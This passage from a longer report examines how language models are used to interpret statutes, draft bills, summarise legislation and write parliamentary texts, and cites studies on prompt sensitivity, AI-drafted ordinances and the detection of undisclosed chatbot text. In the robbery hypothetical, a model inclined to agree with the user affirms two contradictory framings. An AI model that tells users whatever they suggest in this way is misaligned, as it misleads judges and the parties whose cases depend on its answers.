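Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Purushothama and colleagues compared models with something close to such a poll. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 American native speakers of English judged the 138 insurance scenarios, about 30 for each. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 15 models, using nine wordings. Some wordings only reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and others added a negative.

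All nine wordings produced the same judgement in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This figure understates how consistent the models would be in practice, because the test included questions that people also find confusing, such as whether the model disagreed that someone was *not* covered. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same judgement to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. But simpler changes in wording also mattered. When the researchers asked the largest Llama model whether it agreed that the person was "not covered" instead of "covered", the share of losses it judged to be covered shifted by about 45 percentage points.

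GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. On the plainest wording, it agreed with most people in 83% of scenarios. That figure is inflated because the researchers already had the human answers when they chose the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61% of scenarios. GPT-4 sometimes differed widely from people. In one scenario, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and the paint in it leaked through the floor. The policy covered damage from a flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

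Purushothama and colleagues conclude that an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of the tool. That depends partly on how well judges do without it. They report that Eric Martínez, using questions from decided American cases, found that GPT-4 agreed with most lay people on 78% of items, and on 83% where lay people had a clear majority view. He concluded that models match that view at least as well as courts do. If he is right, a judge who relies on intuition and a dictionary could do worse than one who consults a model. But the comparison is of averages, and a judge deciding a single case cannot tell whether the model is wrong in that case.

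Kruse (2026) found more favourable evidence by using GPT-4o to simulate the 2,835 people in Tobia's 2020 study of the word "vehicle", with realistic demographic profiles. The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real participants' answers. This result is promising, but it covers only one much-discussed word. Tobia's study had been public for years, so its findings may have been in the model's training data, a concern Kruse addresses. A contract dispute over an unusual word would be a harder test.

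The insurance experiment used older models, most of them with little or no tuning. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which GPT-5, when set to reason before answering, was fairly stable across wordings but still did not match people's judgements well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to wording than small ones but can still give implausible answers. Better models may therefore give consistent answers that are still wrong, and a judge who sees the same answer every time may trust it too much.

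These experiments asked models to apply a word to facts, so they do not directly test the use Newsom came to prefer, which is asking for a general definition, as one would with a dictionary. Asking for a definition avoids having the chatbot decide the case, but it leaves the hardest step undone, which is deciding whether the word covers the facts. ChatGPT's definition of landscaping, for example, did not mention trampolines.

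### Two fair questions about one robbery

Suppose a judge in a case like *Deleon* asks a chatbot how ordinary people would describe what happened to the cashier. The judge could fairly ask, "A robber pointed a gun at a cashier, who stayed behind the counter and handed over the money. Do you agree that ordinary speakers would say the cashier was physically restrained?" The judge could also fairly give the same facts but end with, "Do you agree that ordinary speakers would say the cashier was threatened but not physically restrained?" A model inclined to agree with the user could answer yes to both. The first answer would support an offence level of 22 and the second a level of 20, but a judge who asked only one of the questions would see no sign of the inconsistency.

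Asking both would expose the contradiction, and the judge should then report that the model's answers did not settle the point. If the answers are consistent, the judge still needs to record enough for the parties to challenge them. The record should include the exact text of every question and answer, including dropped questions and less clear answers. It should also give the model's name and version, the date, any settings the judge could change, and whether each question began a new conversation, since earlier messages can influence later answers. Newsom's appendix to *Deleon* contains much of this. A judge should also note whether the chatbot could search the web, because a chatbot that can search might find the lower court's ruling in the same case and repeat its reading.

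Asking the same question repeatedly would show how close a call it is. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) proposes generating many answers and sorting them into fixed categories, so a judge could report, for instance, that 14 of 20 definitions required physical contact. The judge should choose the questions and categories before seeing any answers. Kruse's proposed "Ordinary Meaning Bot" goes further by locking the prompt, so that a judge cannot reword it to suit a result. A locked prompt can still be poor. McAdams and Engel compared GPT's answers with people's and found that some prompts failed. The best one asked for a belief and had GPT reply on a graded scale.

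The parties should see this record before the judge rules. If the judge consults a chatbot while writing the opinion, they have no chance to propose a different wording or show that the model is wrong about the word. In *Ross*, the majority and the dissent could answer each other's queries, but Ross and the prosecutors could not. The record should contain nothing confidential because, as Howard warned, a tool that trains on what judges type could reveal their deliberations before they rule.

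## Bills drafted with chatbots

Language models also help write the statutes that judges later interpret. The first legislators to draft with them mostly wanted to make a point. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California congressman, used ChatGPT to write a nonbinding resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI, and called it the first federal legislation written by AI, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*. The same year Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help draft a bill regulating programs like ChatGPT. The bill credited the program and attributed any errors to the bill's human authors.

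A more consequential case came from Porto Alegre, Brazil, where city councilman Ramiro Rosário revealed in late November 2023 that ChatGPT had written an ordinance the 35-member council had already adopted. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) reports that he typed a 49-word prompt and received a complete draft, with justifications, within seconds. He said he made no substantial changes to it. He had hidden its origin because he believed the council would otherwise never have voted on it.

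### From novelty to routine

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) reports a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44% of state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. These figures cover every kind of use, so the share who draft bills with AI must be smaller. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative, uses the chatbot Grok to refine first drafts of bills and check them for constitutional problems.

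Both chambers of the US Congress allow staff to use several chatbots for official work. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), House guidance forbids staff from using them to finalise legislation, but not from using them to help write it. One Republican aide said he used Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. In January 2026 a group of House conservatives published a $1.6 trillion budget plan prepared with an AI tool they called the "Byrd Bot". Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) explains that the tool generates text meant to comply with the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate may put in certain budget bills.

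Parliaments elsewhere have focused more on tools for sorting and checking. The Italian Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that compares bills with drafting standards, and Brazil's Chamber uses a program called Ulysses to classify legislative material (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*).

### Drafts that arrive at the House Office of the Legislative Counsel

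In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-written drafts were straining the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. Its reporter, Owen Dahlkamp, spoke to eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. According to The Next Web's summary of the interviews, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, some of the drafts come from congressional staff and some from outside groups, which have long sent members proposed wording. Gizmodo adds that one of Politico's anonymous sources considered people outside Congress a big part of the problem.

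An anonymous person who had advised the office on technology said that the office spent more time fixing AI drafts than it would need to write the bills from scratch. This is one person's estimate, without timings to support it. Warren Burke, who heads the office, had made a related point in testimony in March 2026, writing that text from outside the office, whether produced by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. Fixing other people's drafts was therefore already slow, and chatbots let many more people produce them.

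The order of work is part of the reason. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned congressional staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before writing the text. In the mid-1990s the House's tax committee began to require statutory language before its members met to amend a proposal, so text could be written before the policy was settled.

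A chatbot takes this reversal further because it can turn a one-line idea into what looks like a finished bill, filling the gaps with plausible definitions, exceptions and penalties. A lawyer who receives the bill has to find out which provisions the sponsor wanted and which the model supplied, then check each one against existing law. Drafting from scratch requires the same conversation with the sponsor's staff, but the lawyer does not have to sort the provisions. The draft may also have anchored the staff's thinking, and they may now defend a provision they would not have asked for.

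Politico's sources described three kinds of error. The first concerns the legal form of a benefit. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI would miss the difference between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant. Suppose a sponsor wants to give families $1,000 towards childcare. A $1,000 credit cuts a family's tax bill by $1,000. A $1,000 deduction cuts only the family's taxable income, so it saves $220 for a family taxed at 22% and nothing for a family that owes no tax. With an exclusion, money the family receives, perhaps from an employer, does not count as taxable income. A grant can reach families who owe no tax, but an agency has to run it and Congress has to fund it.

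The second kind is the wrong statutory reference. If a bill amends paragraph (2) of a section when the sponsor meant paragraph (3), it may try to delete words that are not there or alter a rule nobody meant to change. American courts sometimes correct an obvious slip, but only when the intended wording is clear. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, said that incorrect references were sure to introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

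### A definition that leaves out Washington

The third kind of error is a definition that is too narrow. A person who works with the office gave Politico the example of a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

Suppose that a bill creates a $510 million grant programme and requires an agency to divide the money equally among the states. The sponsor wants to include DC but does not mention it in the prompt, and the chatbot defines "State" as each of the 50 states. If the bill becomes law with that definition, the agency has to reject DC's application because it may spend the money only as the statute allows. DC misses out on the $10 million the sponsor intended it to have, and each state receives $200,000 more than intended.

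DC could sue, but it would probably lose. The word "means" makes the definition complete, and courts generally follow a statute's own definition even when it is narrower than everyday usage. A later statement by the sponsor that she had wanted to include DC would carry little weight against clear text that both chambers had passed. Congress would have to amend the statute to include DC, and members from the 50 states would have a small financial reason to delay.

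A definition of "State" that covers only the 50 states is hard to recognise as an error because Congress may sometimes want to limit a programme that way. Only someone who knows the policy can tell whether it is a mistake. The bill might also add the programme to an older statute that already defines "State" to include DC and the territories. The programme would then need no definition of its own, and the chatbot's definition would replace the older one for the new section. A chatbot that had seen only the sponsor's prompt could not have known about the older definition.

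### What the workload figures measure

The office was busy before chatbots became common. Burke's April 2025 testimony, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, reported that the office had prepared 30,494 bills during the 2023–24 Congress, almost three times the 10,564 that members introduced, as well as 21,484 amendments. The number of lawyers had risen from 47 in 2018 to 73, but their average experience had fallen from 15.5 years to 12.1. The experts in each area of law also train the new recruits, so repairing AI drafts takes up the time of the people the office can least spare.

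News reports of the strain cited a 72% rise in requests for legislation, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the previous Congress to 5,623 in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. Over the first 13 months, the rise was only 5.7%, from 21,979 requests to 23,239, according to Burke's testimony of March 2026. If the office counted requests the same way in both sets of figures, requests over the remaining eleven months fell by about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616, which means much of the early surge came from requests being made earlier in the term.

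These figures do not include a count of AI drafts, and the number of requests does not show whether each has become harder to handle. In March 2026, Burke was still anticipating the extra work, writing that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload". The evidence that AI has added to the workload comes from the interviews published five months later.

One of the office's remedies could bring more AI-written text to the House. In 2025 it created a "formatting only" track for clients who have their own text and do not want legal review. The track leaves the lawyers more time for other bills, and an introduced bill has no legal force. But a chatbot's draft can now reach the House in the proper format before any of the office's lawyers has examined its substance. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, told McQue about a similar worry in her state, that a lobbyist could hand a committee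 AI-written language that legislative counsel never reviews. She knew of no case of this happening.

Politico also reported that no bill voted on by either chamber of Congress had turned out to be entirely AI-written. Bills could still contain AI-written sections, and a staffer told Politico that admitting to AI use still felt taboo. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, a preliminary study that relies on AI-detection software, Decker sees no reason so far to worry that AI is influencing legislation. Detection software would probably miss a definition that a chatbot wrote and a lawyer then edited, so neither finding rules out small contributions to enacted law.

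### Legislatures with few staff

The case for AI drafting is strongest where legislators have little other help. South Dakota's legislature has about 60 staff for research and drafting, the fewest of any state. Roe works full time as a farmland appraiser and serves in the legislature for up to 40 days a year. Amber Hulse, a state senator there, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative, told The Economist that research that used to take him hours now takes minutes.

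For such a legislator, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's draft may be a lobbyist's. A lobbyist knows the subject and has a client, so may leave things out deliberately, whereas a chatbot's omissions are usually accidental. The legislator can also ask the chatbot to compare the lobbyist's text with other states' laws. Priestley found California's rules on state-held data this way, then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on those rules. She also uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings, and says she has caught some of them lying.

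Chatbots can make errors that mislead a legislator who has no one to ask. Hoheisel finds that they invent the most when asked about court decisions. Roe sometimes runs a prompt ten or a hundred times to settle on an answer, but even the most common answer can be wrong. In South Dakota, lawyers, editors and researchers still review bills, John McCullough, the head of the state's research council, told The Economist. If AI drafts multiply faster than reviewers can read them, the legislatures that gain most from the drafting help will be the first to lose this check.

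### AI as author and AI as checker

Models can also look for faults in bills that people have written. A mistake in Estonian gambling legislation, for example, let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month. According to Stokel-Walker, a member of the public found the mistake with an AI error-finder they had built using AI-written code. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged the Estonian parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

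When a language model drafts a bill, its mistakes stay in the text until someone finds them. If it only checks a bill, a false alarm takes a lawyer a few minutes to dismiss, and a missed error leaves the bill as it was. Suppose a bill contains 400 references to existing law, four of them wrong. A checker that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones will produce about 23 warnings. A lawyer can look those up quickly, whereas looking up all 400 might take days.

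The lawyer may then treat the other 377 references as safe, although one of them is wrong. This automation bias can make a checker harmful if it replaces a full review, but the checker is a clear gain where nobody would have reviewed the references anyway. Nobody has reported how many false alarms the Estonian checker raised or which errors it missed, so its one success does not show how often such a checker is right. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a suitable test to McQue. Trained people and language models would look for errors in the same draft legislation, and researchers would compare the results.

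The House already has a more limited tool, the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change the United States Code. Ballou (2020) told Congress that his office and the House Clerk were making it available to show how drafts would affect existing law and differ from other drafts. It uses software that processes language, but it returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. Hershowitz told Politico that it therefore does not hallucinate. If a bill cites a paragraph that does not exist, the tool should return an error, and if it cites a real but wrong paragraph, the change should appear in a strange place, where a lawyer can notice it. The tool would not help with the definition that left out DC, because it would insert that definition exactly where the bill directed.

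Finding that kind of mistake requires a separate statement of the policy. If the sponsor wrote one page on who should receive the money, a lawyer or a model could check the bill against it and flag that DC was missing. This would restore some of the discussion that Hussey used to have before drafting. TaxProf Blog suggests that AI could help recover lost expertise if staff went back and forth with it instead of using it as the only step between an idea and a bill.

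The lawyers best placed to work this way have had less access to these tools than the people who send them drafts. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups could write with AI while legislative counsel could not use commercial products. This appears to be changing, since Burke testified that a group of his staff is testing Copilot, initially for tasks such as legal research.

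In 2025 New Zealand's legislative drafting office, the Parliamentary Counsel Office, tested a system that produces first drafts of explanatory notes, which describe a bill clause by clause. The office was concerned about relying on it too much and about control of its data. Explanatory notes are not law, so a mistake in one does less damage than a mistake in a clause, though it can mislead members before they vote. The notes could also work as a rough test of the bill. If a model that has seen only the clause explains it in a way the drafter did not expect, other readers may misunderstand it too.

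### Whose intention is in the text?

Many judges interpret an unclear statute by asking what the legislature meant. Rabanos and Spaić ask whether that question makes sense if a model chose the words. They distinguish the intention to make a law at all (type intention), to make a law with particular content (token intention), and to change how people behave (causal intention). In Porto Alegre, Rosário wanted an ordinance that would have an effect, but on their analysis no one intended ChatGPT's wording.

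In February 2024, they tested ChatGPT by asking it for a statute prohibiting people from carrying guns in public places. Its draft defined a firearm as any device designed to fire a projectile by an explosive, compressed gas "or any other mechanism". Read literally, this covers a slingshot, and perhaps a toy dart gun. The draft also exempted licensed security guards and allowed fines and imprisonment for violations. The prompt had mentioned none of this. If a legislature enacted the draft and the police arrested a teenager with a slingshot, a court looking for the sponsor's view of slingshots would find that the sponsor never had one.

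Rabanos and Spaić argue that a text can be law without an author's intention. They reason that many legal philosophers consider intention necessary for making law, that language models have none, and that the Porto Alegre ordinance is nevertheless law. They prefer to drop the requirement rather than rely on the intention of whoever wrote the prompt, because a short prompt specifies little of the detailed wording. On their view, a text is law if it meets the legal system's requirements and people use it as law, and its readers determine what it means.

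Rabanos and Spaić end with a story about a tribe that finds a book of rules in the forest and decides to live by it. Later someone discovers that cats walking on typewriters produced the text and that a man selected the parts that made sense. The tribe's rules seem just as binding after the discovery. But the story supports a simpler conclusion than the one they draw, because the tribe meant to adopt the book. Porto Alegre's councillors likewise meant to enact the text before them. A law can have intentions behind it even if its drafter has none, because the person or program that drafts a law is not its legislator.

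### The vote as the source of authority

According to the argument from adoption, members' contribution to a statute is the decision to make its text law, and they contribute this equally when a chatbot wrote the draft. Ordinary practice supports the argument. Cross and Gluck (2023) note that the nonpartisan staff of the two Legislative Counsel offices write the text of most federal legislation. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) notes that lobbyists and interest groups also write bills that members adopt with few changes. If a statute were valid only when elected members had chosen its words, few statutes would be valid.

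Francesca Poggi, an Italian legal philosopher whom Rabanos and Spaić discuss, thinks the members of a legislature share an intention to follow a procedure and to accept its result as law, but not an intention that the text have one particular meaning. On her view, the vote gives the text its authority but does not settle what an unclear word in it means.

The drafter's identity hardly matters to judges who ask only how a reader would ordinarily understand the words. It matters more when judges draw inferences by assuming that a statute was carefully drafted. If one section punishes people who "knowingly" break a rule and the next section omits the word, a court may conclude that the legislature left it out on purpose. That inference is sound when a trained drafter controls the wording. If a model varied its phrasing by chance and nobody noticed, the court would be treating an accident as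 a choice, and someone could go to prison as a result.

Human drafting also produces such accidents, especially when a statute combines many people's amendments, so the inference that wording is deliberate has always been partly a fiction. The objection is therefore strongest against AI text that no trained drafter has reviewed. Once legislative counsel has reviewed the bill and made its terms consistent, a lawyer has decided whether to include "knowingly."

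Another objection is that members may vote without knowing that a chatbot drafted the text. They cannot study every bill, so they rely on the sponsor, the committee and the drafters to have thought about it. Rosário's colleagues may have assumed that someone had considered each clause of the ordinance. A vote based on that mistaken assumption is still valid, just as it would be if a lobbyist had secretly written the text. But knowing the text's origin would have helped members decide how closely to read it, which is a good reason to tell them before the vote.

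Priestley has raised the concern that companies could shape their language models' output in their own favour when legislators use those models to draft laws that apply to the companies. When she asked chatbots about the harms of AI, they gave her evidence of risk, but one legislator's experience cannot show whether a model would also draft strict rules for its maker. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, fears that because models learn from existing laws, they may reproduce old approaches when legislators want to depart from them.

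Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, wants the state constitution to limit AI drafting. NPR reports that she planned to introduce an amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A law in which AI had replaced human decisions would be invalid. Legislators could still use AI for research, comparison and summaries. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber and then voter approval.

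Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human decisions. Under the argument from adoption, AI never replaces them because members always vote, so the amendment would invalidate nothing. If courts instead examined how a statute was drafted, anyone fined under a California statute could demand the chat logs of the members and staff who worked on it. A court would then have to decide how much of the drafting a person had actually considered, perhaps years after the people involved had left.

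## Chatbots in parliamentary research, motions and statements

Most of what a legislature writes never becomes law. Researchers summarise bills, ministers make statements, and members table motions, which are formal proposals for the chamber to consider. These texts are not legally binding, but members rely on them to decide how to vote, and voters and sometimes courts read them later to find out what a politician wanted. For example, if researchers write only that a grant bill gives money to "the states", a member who cares about Washington DC would have no reason to check whether the bill defines "states" in a way that excludes it.

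### Bill summaries in Congress

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, is the nonpartisan research arm of the US Congress. According to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a 1970 law requires CRS to summarise bills that reach the floor, and it produced 6,500 summaries in the 2024 fiscal year. FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform* reports that Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian, told senators in May 2026 that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress, too many for a staff of 12.

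Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported that CRS was developing five language models, in the hope that analysts could spend less time on summaries and more on analysis. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports the results that CRS director Karen Donfried gave a House committee on 25 June 2026. CRS had tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The news site Legis1 puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 would have met the standards.

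The low figure is hard to interpret, because reports of the hearing do not name the models or explain how CRS applied the four standards. If a summary had to meet all of them, a single wrong date could fail it, though a member might still have found it useful as a rough guide to the bill. The reports also give no pass rate for analysts' own first drafts. The figure pools six models, so it does not show how well the best one did, and Newlen had earlier called the results mixed, with "some models successful, some not", according to Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps, AI Ambitions*. But if each model wrote a sixth of the summaries, even a model that wrote every passing one would have passed less than 18% of the time. Some of the models probably date from 2024 and were much weaker than those available by the time of the hearing.

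George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Researchers trained two models to analyse the FoRGED Act, a defence reform bill, and an expert panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed the output. The panel often found the summaries and comparisons helpful, but thought the writing was less persuasive than human drafters' work and showed less understanding of the politics. The two results are compatible because a staffer who already knows the subject can use a summary that CRS could not publish under its own name.

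A failed draft can also save time if an analyst can repair it quickly, but the analyst still has to read the bill and often the law it changes. To find out whether the models help, CRS would need to time its analysts with and without drafts, because the pass rate doesn't measure time saved.

Donfried asked Congress for a recurring $1.6 million to pay for five data scientists and AI developers and for more specialised models that could handle confidential information. The money is part of a $5.4 million request for a secure platform in the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). The Library would use the platform to train its own models, beginning with one for CRS trained on legislative data. CRS also plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot over twelve months.

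In the meantime, CRS has broken the work into steps to see which ones a model can do. In the exchanges published in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried's example was identifying which bills are about to reach the floor, so that analysts summarise those first. This is a sensible place to start because a wrong prediction delays a summary, which is less harmful than misinforming readers with a wrong one.

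Members' offices already use AI tools without waiting for CRS. In an opening statement published by the Committee on House Administration, its chairman, Bryan Steil, praised a tool that Representative Keith Self's staff had built to summarise bills, recommend floor strategies and draft regulatory impact statements. Steil said the tool cost less than a dollar to run, but he gave no measure of its accuracy. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had said that "most staff" use AI, after an amendment summary she submitted to the House Rules Committee turned out to contain the words "Claude responded".

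### Guessing the reasons for a Romanian bill

Bills in many countries come with a memorandum in which the sponsors explain why they want the change. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct these reasons for 15 Romanian law proposals. They gave six models a description of each legal change and asked each model five times for the most likely official memorandum, which produced 450 answers. Another language model compared every answer with the real memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5.

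GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, and three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. Scores for factual agreement were lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the official arguments but 4.09 for facts, because it often found the right kind of argument but supported it with invented article numbers or wrong dates. A busy legislator would probably notice a missing argument sooner than a wrong article number.

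The models did best on proposals that carried out European Union directives or changed procedures, where memoranda follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on politically unusual proposals, such as one to set aside money for a particular religious institution. The text of such a proposal does not reveal who wanted it or why, so the models wrote plausible general reasons instead. This is a serious fault because a memorandum is meant to record the sponsors' actual reasons. A court that later consulted the memorandum could interpret the law according to a purpose the sponsors did not have.

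A model did the grading and was lenient, so the high scores here do not contradict the CRS result. It never gave less than 3, and it gave one Llama model exactly 4 for argument coverage in 97% of cases. Longer answers also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.56), and the three leading models wrote at least about twice as much as the others. Fifteen proposals are too few to say much about particular kinds of law. The test was harder in one respect than ordinary use, where a sponsor's aide could tell the chatbot the reasons.

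### Detecting chatbot text in Britain and Sweden

Nobody knows how many parliamentary texts are written with the help of chatbots, because the writers do not disclose it. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number from the wording of written statements to the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish Riksdag. Members of parliament put forward the Swedish motions, but ministers make most of the UK statements and civil servants usually draft them, so the UK figures are mainly about government departments.

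To get examples of both human and AI writing, the researchers took 1,400 texts per country from before chatbots were publicly available. They had Google's Gemini summarise each one, then had a model write a full text from the summary in a new session. This imitates a politician who types in a few points and asks for a draft. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, while Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the UK ones.

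They then split the texts into paragraphs and trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It gives every word and pair of words a weight, positive if models use it more and negative if people do, and adds the weights up:

score = starting value + sum of (weight × number of times the word or pair appears)

The classifier labels a text machine-written if its score is zero or more. Its weights are open to inspection, so a person whose text it flags can see why. For example, "United Kingdom" raises the score and "UK" lowers it. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" in a generated sample lowered its score from 13.6 to 8.8, still well above zero. On paragraphs not used in training, the classifier was right 95% of the time for the UK and 97% for Sweden, but it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written UK paragraphs and 4.3% of the human-written Swedish ones.

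That error rate would hide a small real effect, so Suvanto and colleagues tested the method on texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, where anything flagged is a false alarm. They used texts from 2021 in the UK and the 2021–22 session in Sweden. Judging each text as a whole produced one false alarm per country. They also looked for texts with at least one machine-written paragraph, counting only paragraphs that scored far from zero. This catches partial use but raises more false alarms, since a typical text has about a dozen paragraphs and any of them could be wrongly flagged.

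| Texts | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK, 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| UK, 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| UK, 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| UK, 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| UK, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Sweden, 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Sweden, 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

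The paragraph figures include false alarms, which a simple correction can remove if their rate has stayed the same and the classifier misses nothing:

estimated share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

This gives about 13% for the UK in 2026 and 8.5% for Sweden in 2025–26. However, the false-alarm rate may have changed. In the UK it was 2.4% in 2021, but 3.5% of texts were flagged in 2022, almost all of them from before ChatGPT's release. Using the 2022 rate lowers the UK estimate only slightly, to about 12%.

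The whole-text result for the UK is less certain. The UK sample has 4,209 texts from five years and four months. At that rate, about 260 would date from the first four months of 2026, so 2.1% is five or six statements. A single department starting to use a chatbot could explain the jump. The Swedish figure is based on many more texts and rises every session, although it leaves out motions shorter than 2,000 characters, about half of the total.

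Suvanto and colleagues warn against comparing the two countries, because the classifier may work better in one language than in the other. Their method also cannot show who used a model, or whether that person asked it for the whole argument or only for smoother sentences. The classifier can also miss text written with a model. Swapping in a few synonyms did not change its result, but when the researchers asked Gemini to make one sample more human-like, it classified the new, much shorter version as human. It could also mistake human writing for a model's if people who read a lot of chatbot prose start to write like it.

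The researchers searched the recent texts for words such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and read every match. No author disclosed using AI.

### Labels and records

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024. As Suvanto and colleagues quote them, parliaments should "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used", and members should be open about when and how they use AI. The guidelines are advice, so the flagged texts did not breach a binding rule. Suvanto and colleagues criticise the guidelines as vague. One passage asks parliaments to say when AI output is "probabilistic rather than factual", although everything a language model writes is probabilistic. The UK government's own framework is more relevant to ministers' statements. It recommends that government employees label generated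 content where possible.

In the United States, the Committee on House Administration and the House's chief administrative officer announced an AI policy for the House on 19 September 2024. Daniel Schuman, who runs a non-profit that works on modernising government, says in his March 2026 *Testimony of Daniel Schuman Before the House Appropriations Subcommittee* that the committee has told the officer to set standards for the use of AI and has directed offices and agencies to catalogue their AI projects. He also says that the House needs a more comprehensive framework. Members could use a catalogue of projects to see which tools the House has, but not to find out that a chatbot wrote Luna's summary.

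The UK House of Commons has even less information about individual use. In April 2026 a member asked whether its officials had used AI in the previous year to help draft legislation. Nick Smith replied for the House of Commons Commission on 22 April, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026). He said that staff who help members with their own bills and amendments can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, as can everyone with a parliamentary account, and "No record is kept of whether or when Copilot is used." Smith added that a member takes responsibility for a bill or amendment by presenting or tabling it.

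This settles who is responsible but doesn't answer the question. Logging every request would answer it, but members need to explore ideas in private. Donfried promised the House committee that nobody would learn what a member had asked CRS, and members would want the same confidentiality from a chatbot. A short statement by the author of each published text would reveal much less, but it would depend on the author's honesty.

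### Do voters need to know?

Politicians have long used speechwriters, and nobody expects a minister to name the civil servant who drafted a statement. On this view, a chatbot is one more helper. A minister who reads a statement, agrees with it and issues it has adopted it, much as members adopt a bill by voting for it, and will answer for it in the chamber.

The argument works if the minister has read the text and agrees with it. A speechwriter, like a good law clerk, makes that more likely by knowing the politician's views and asking about the gaps. A chatbot fills the gaps with whatever is usual. In the Romanian study, that produced respectable reasons for proposals whose real motives were different. A member who tables such a text without much thought misleads voters about the member's reasons for acting, even if every fact in the text is true.

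Voters seem to care whether politicians use AI. Suvanto and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of UK respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants, and research suggesting that citizens value authenticity in politicians above competence. These findings show why politicians stay quiet about using AI, since labelling a text as AI-assisted invites criticism and leaving it unlabelled carries little risk when no records are kept. They do not show that voters have a right to be told, and a concern for authenticity would also count against speechwriters.

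Detection software cannot supply the missing risk of being caught. At the 2021 false-alarm rate, running the paragraph test on every UK statement would wrongly flag nearly 20 a year, and anyone determined to hide chatbot use could rewrite the text until it passed.

The case for a label is strongest for summaries and research, where readers want to know whether the content is right and CRS's trial gives them good reason to ask. They would learn little from "AI-assisted" alone once most offices use chatbots for something, so the label should state who checked the text against the bill. A speech is different because listeners mainly want to know whether the politician means it, and other members can find that out by asking questions. Some written statements and motions contain both figures and opinions, and a member who would not label the opinions could still name the source of the figures.

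## Court rules on use, bans and disclosure

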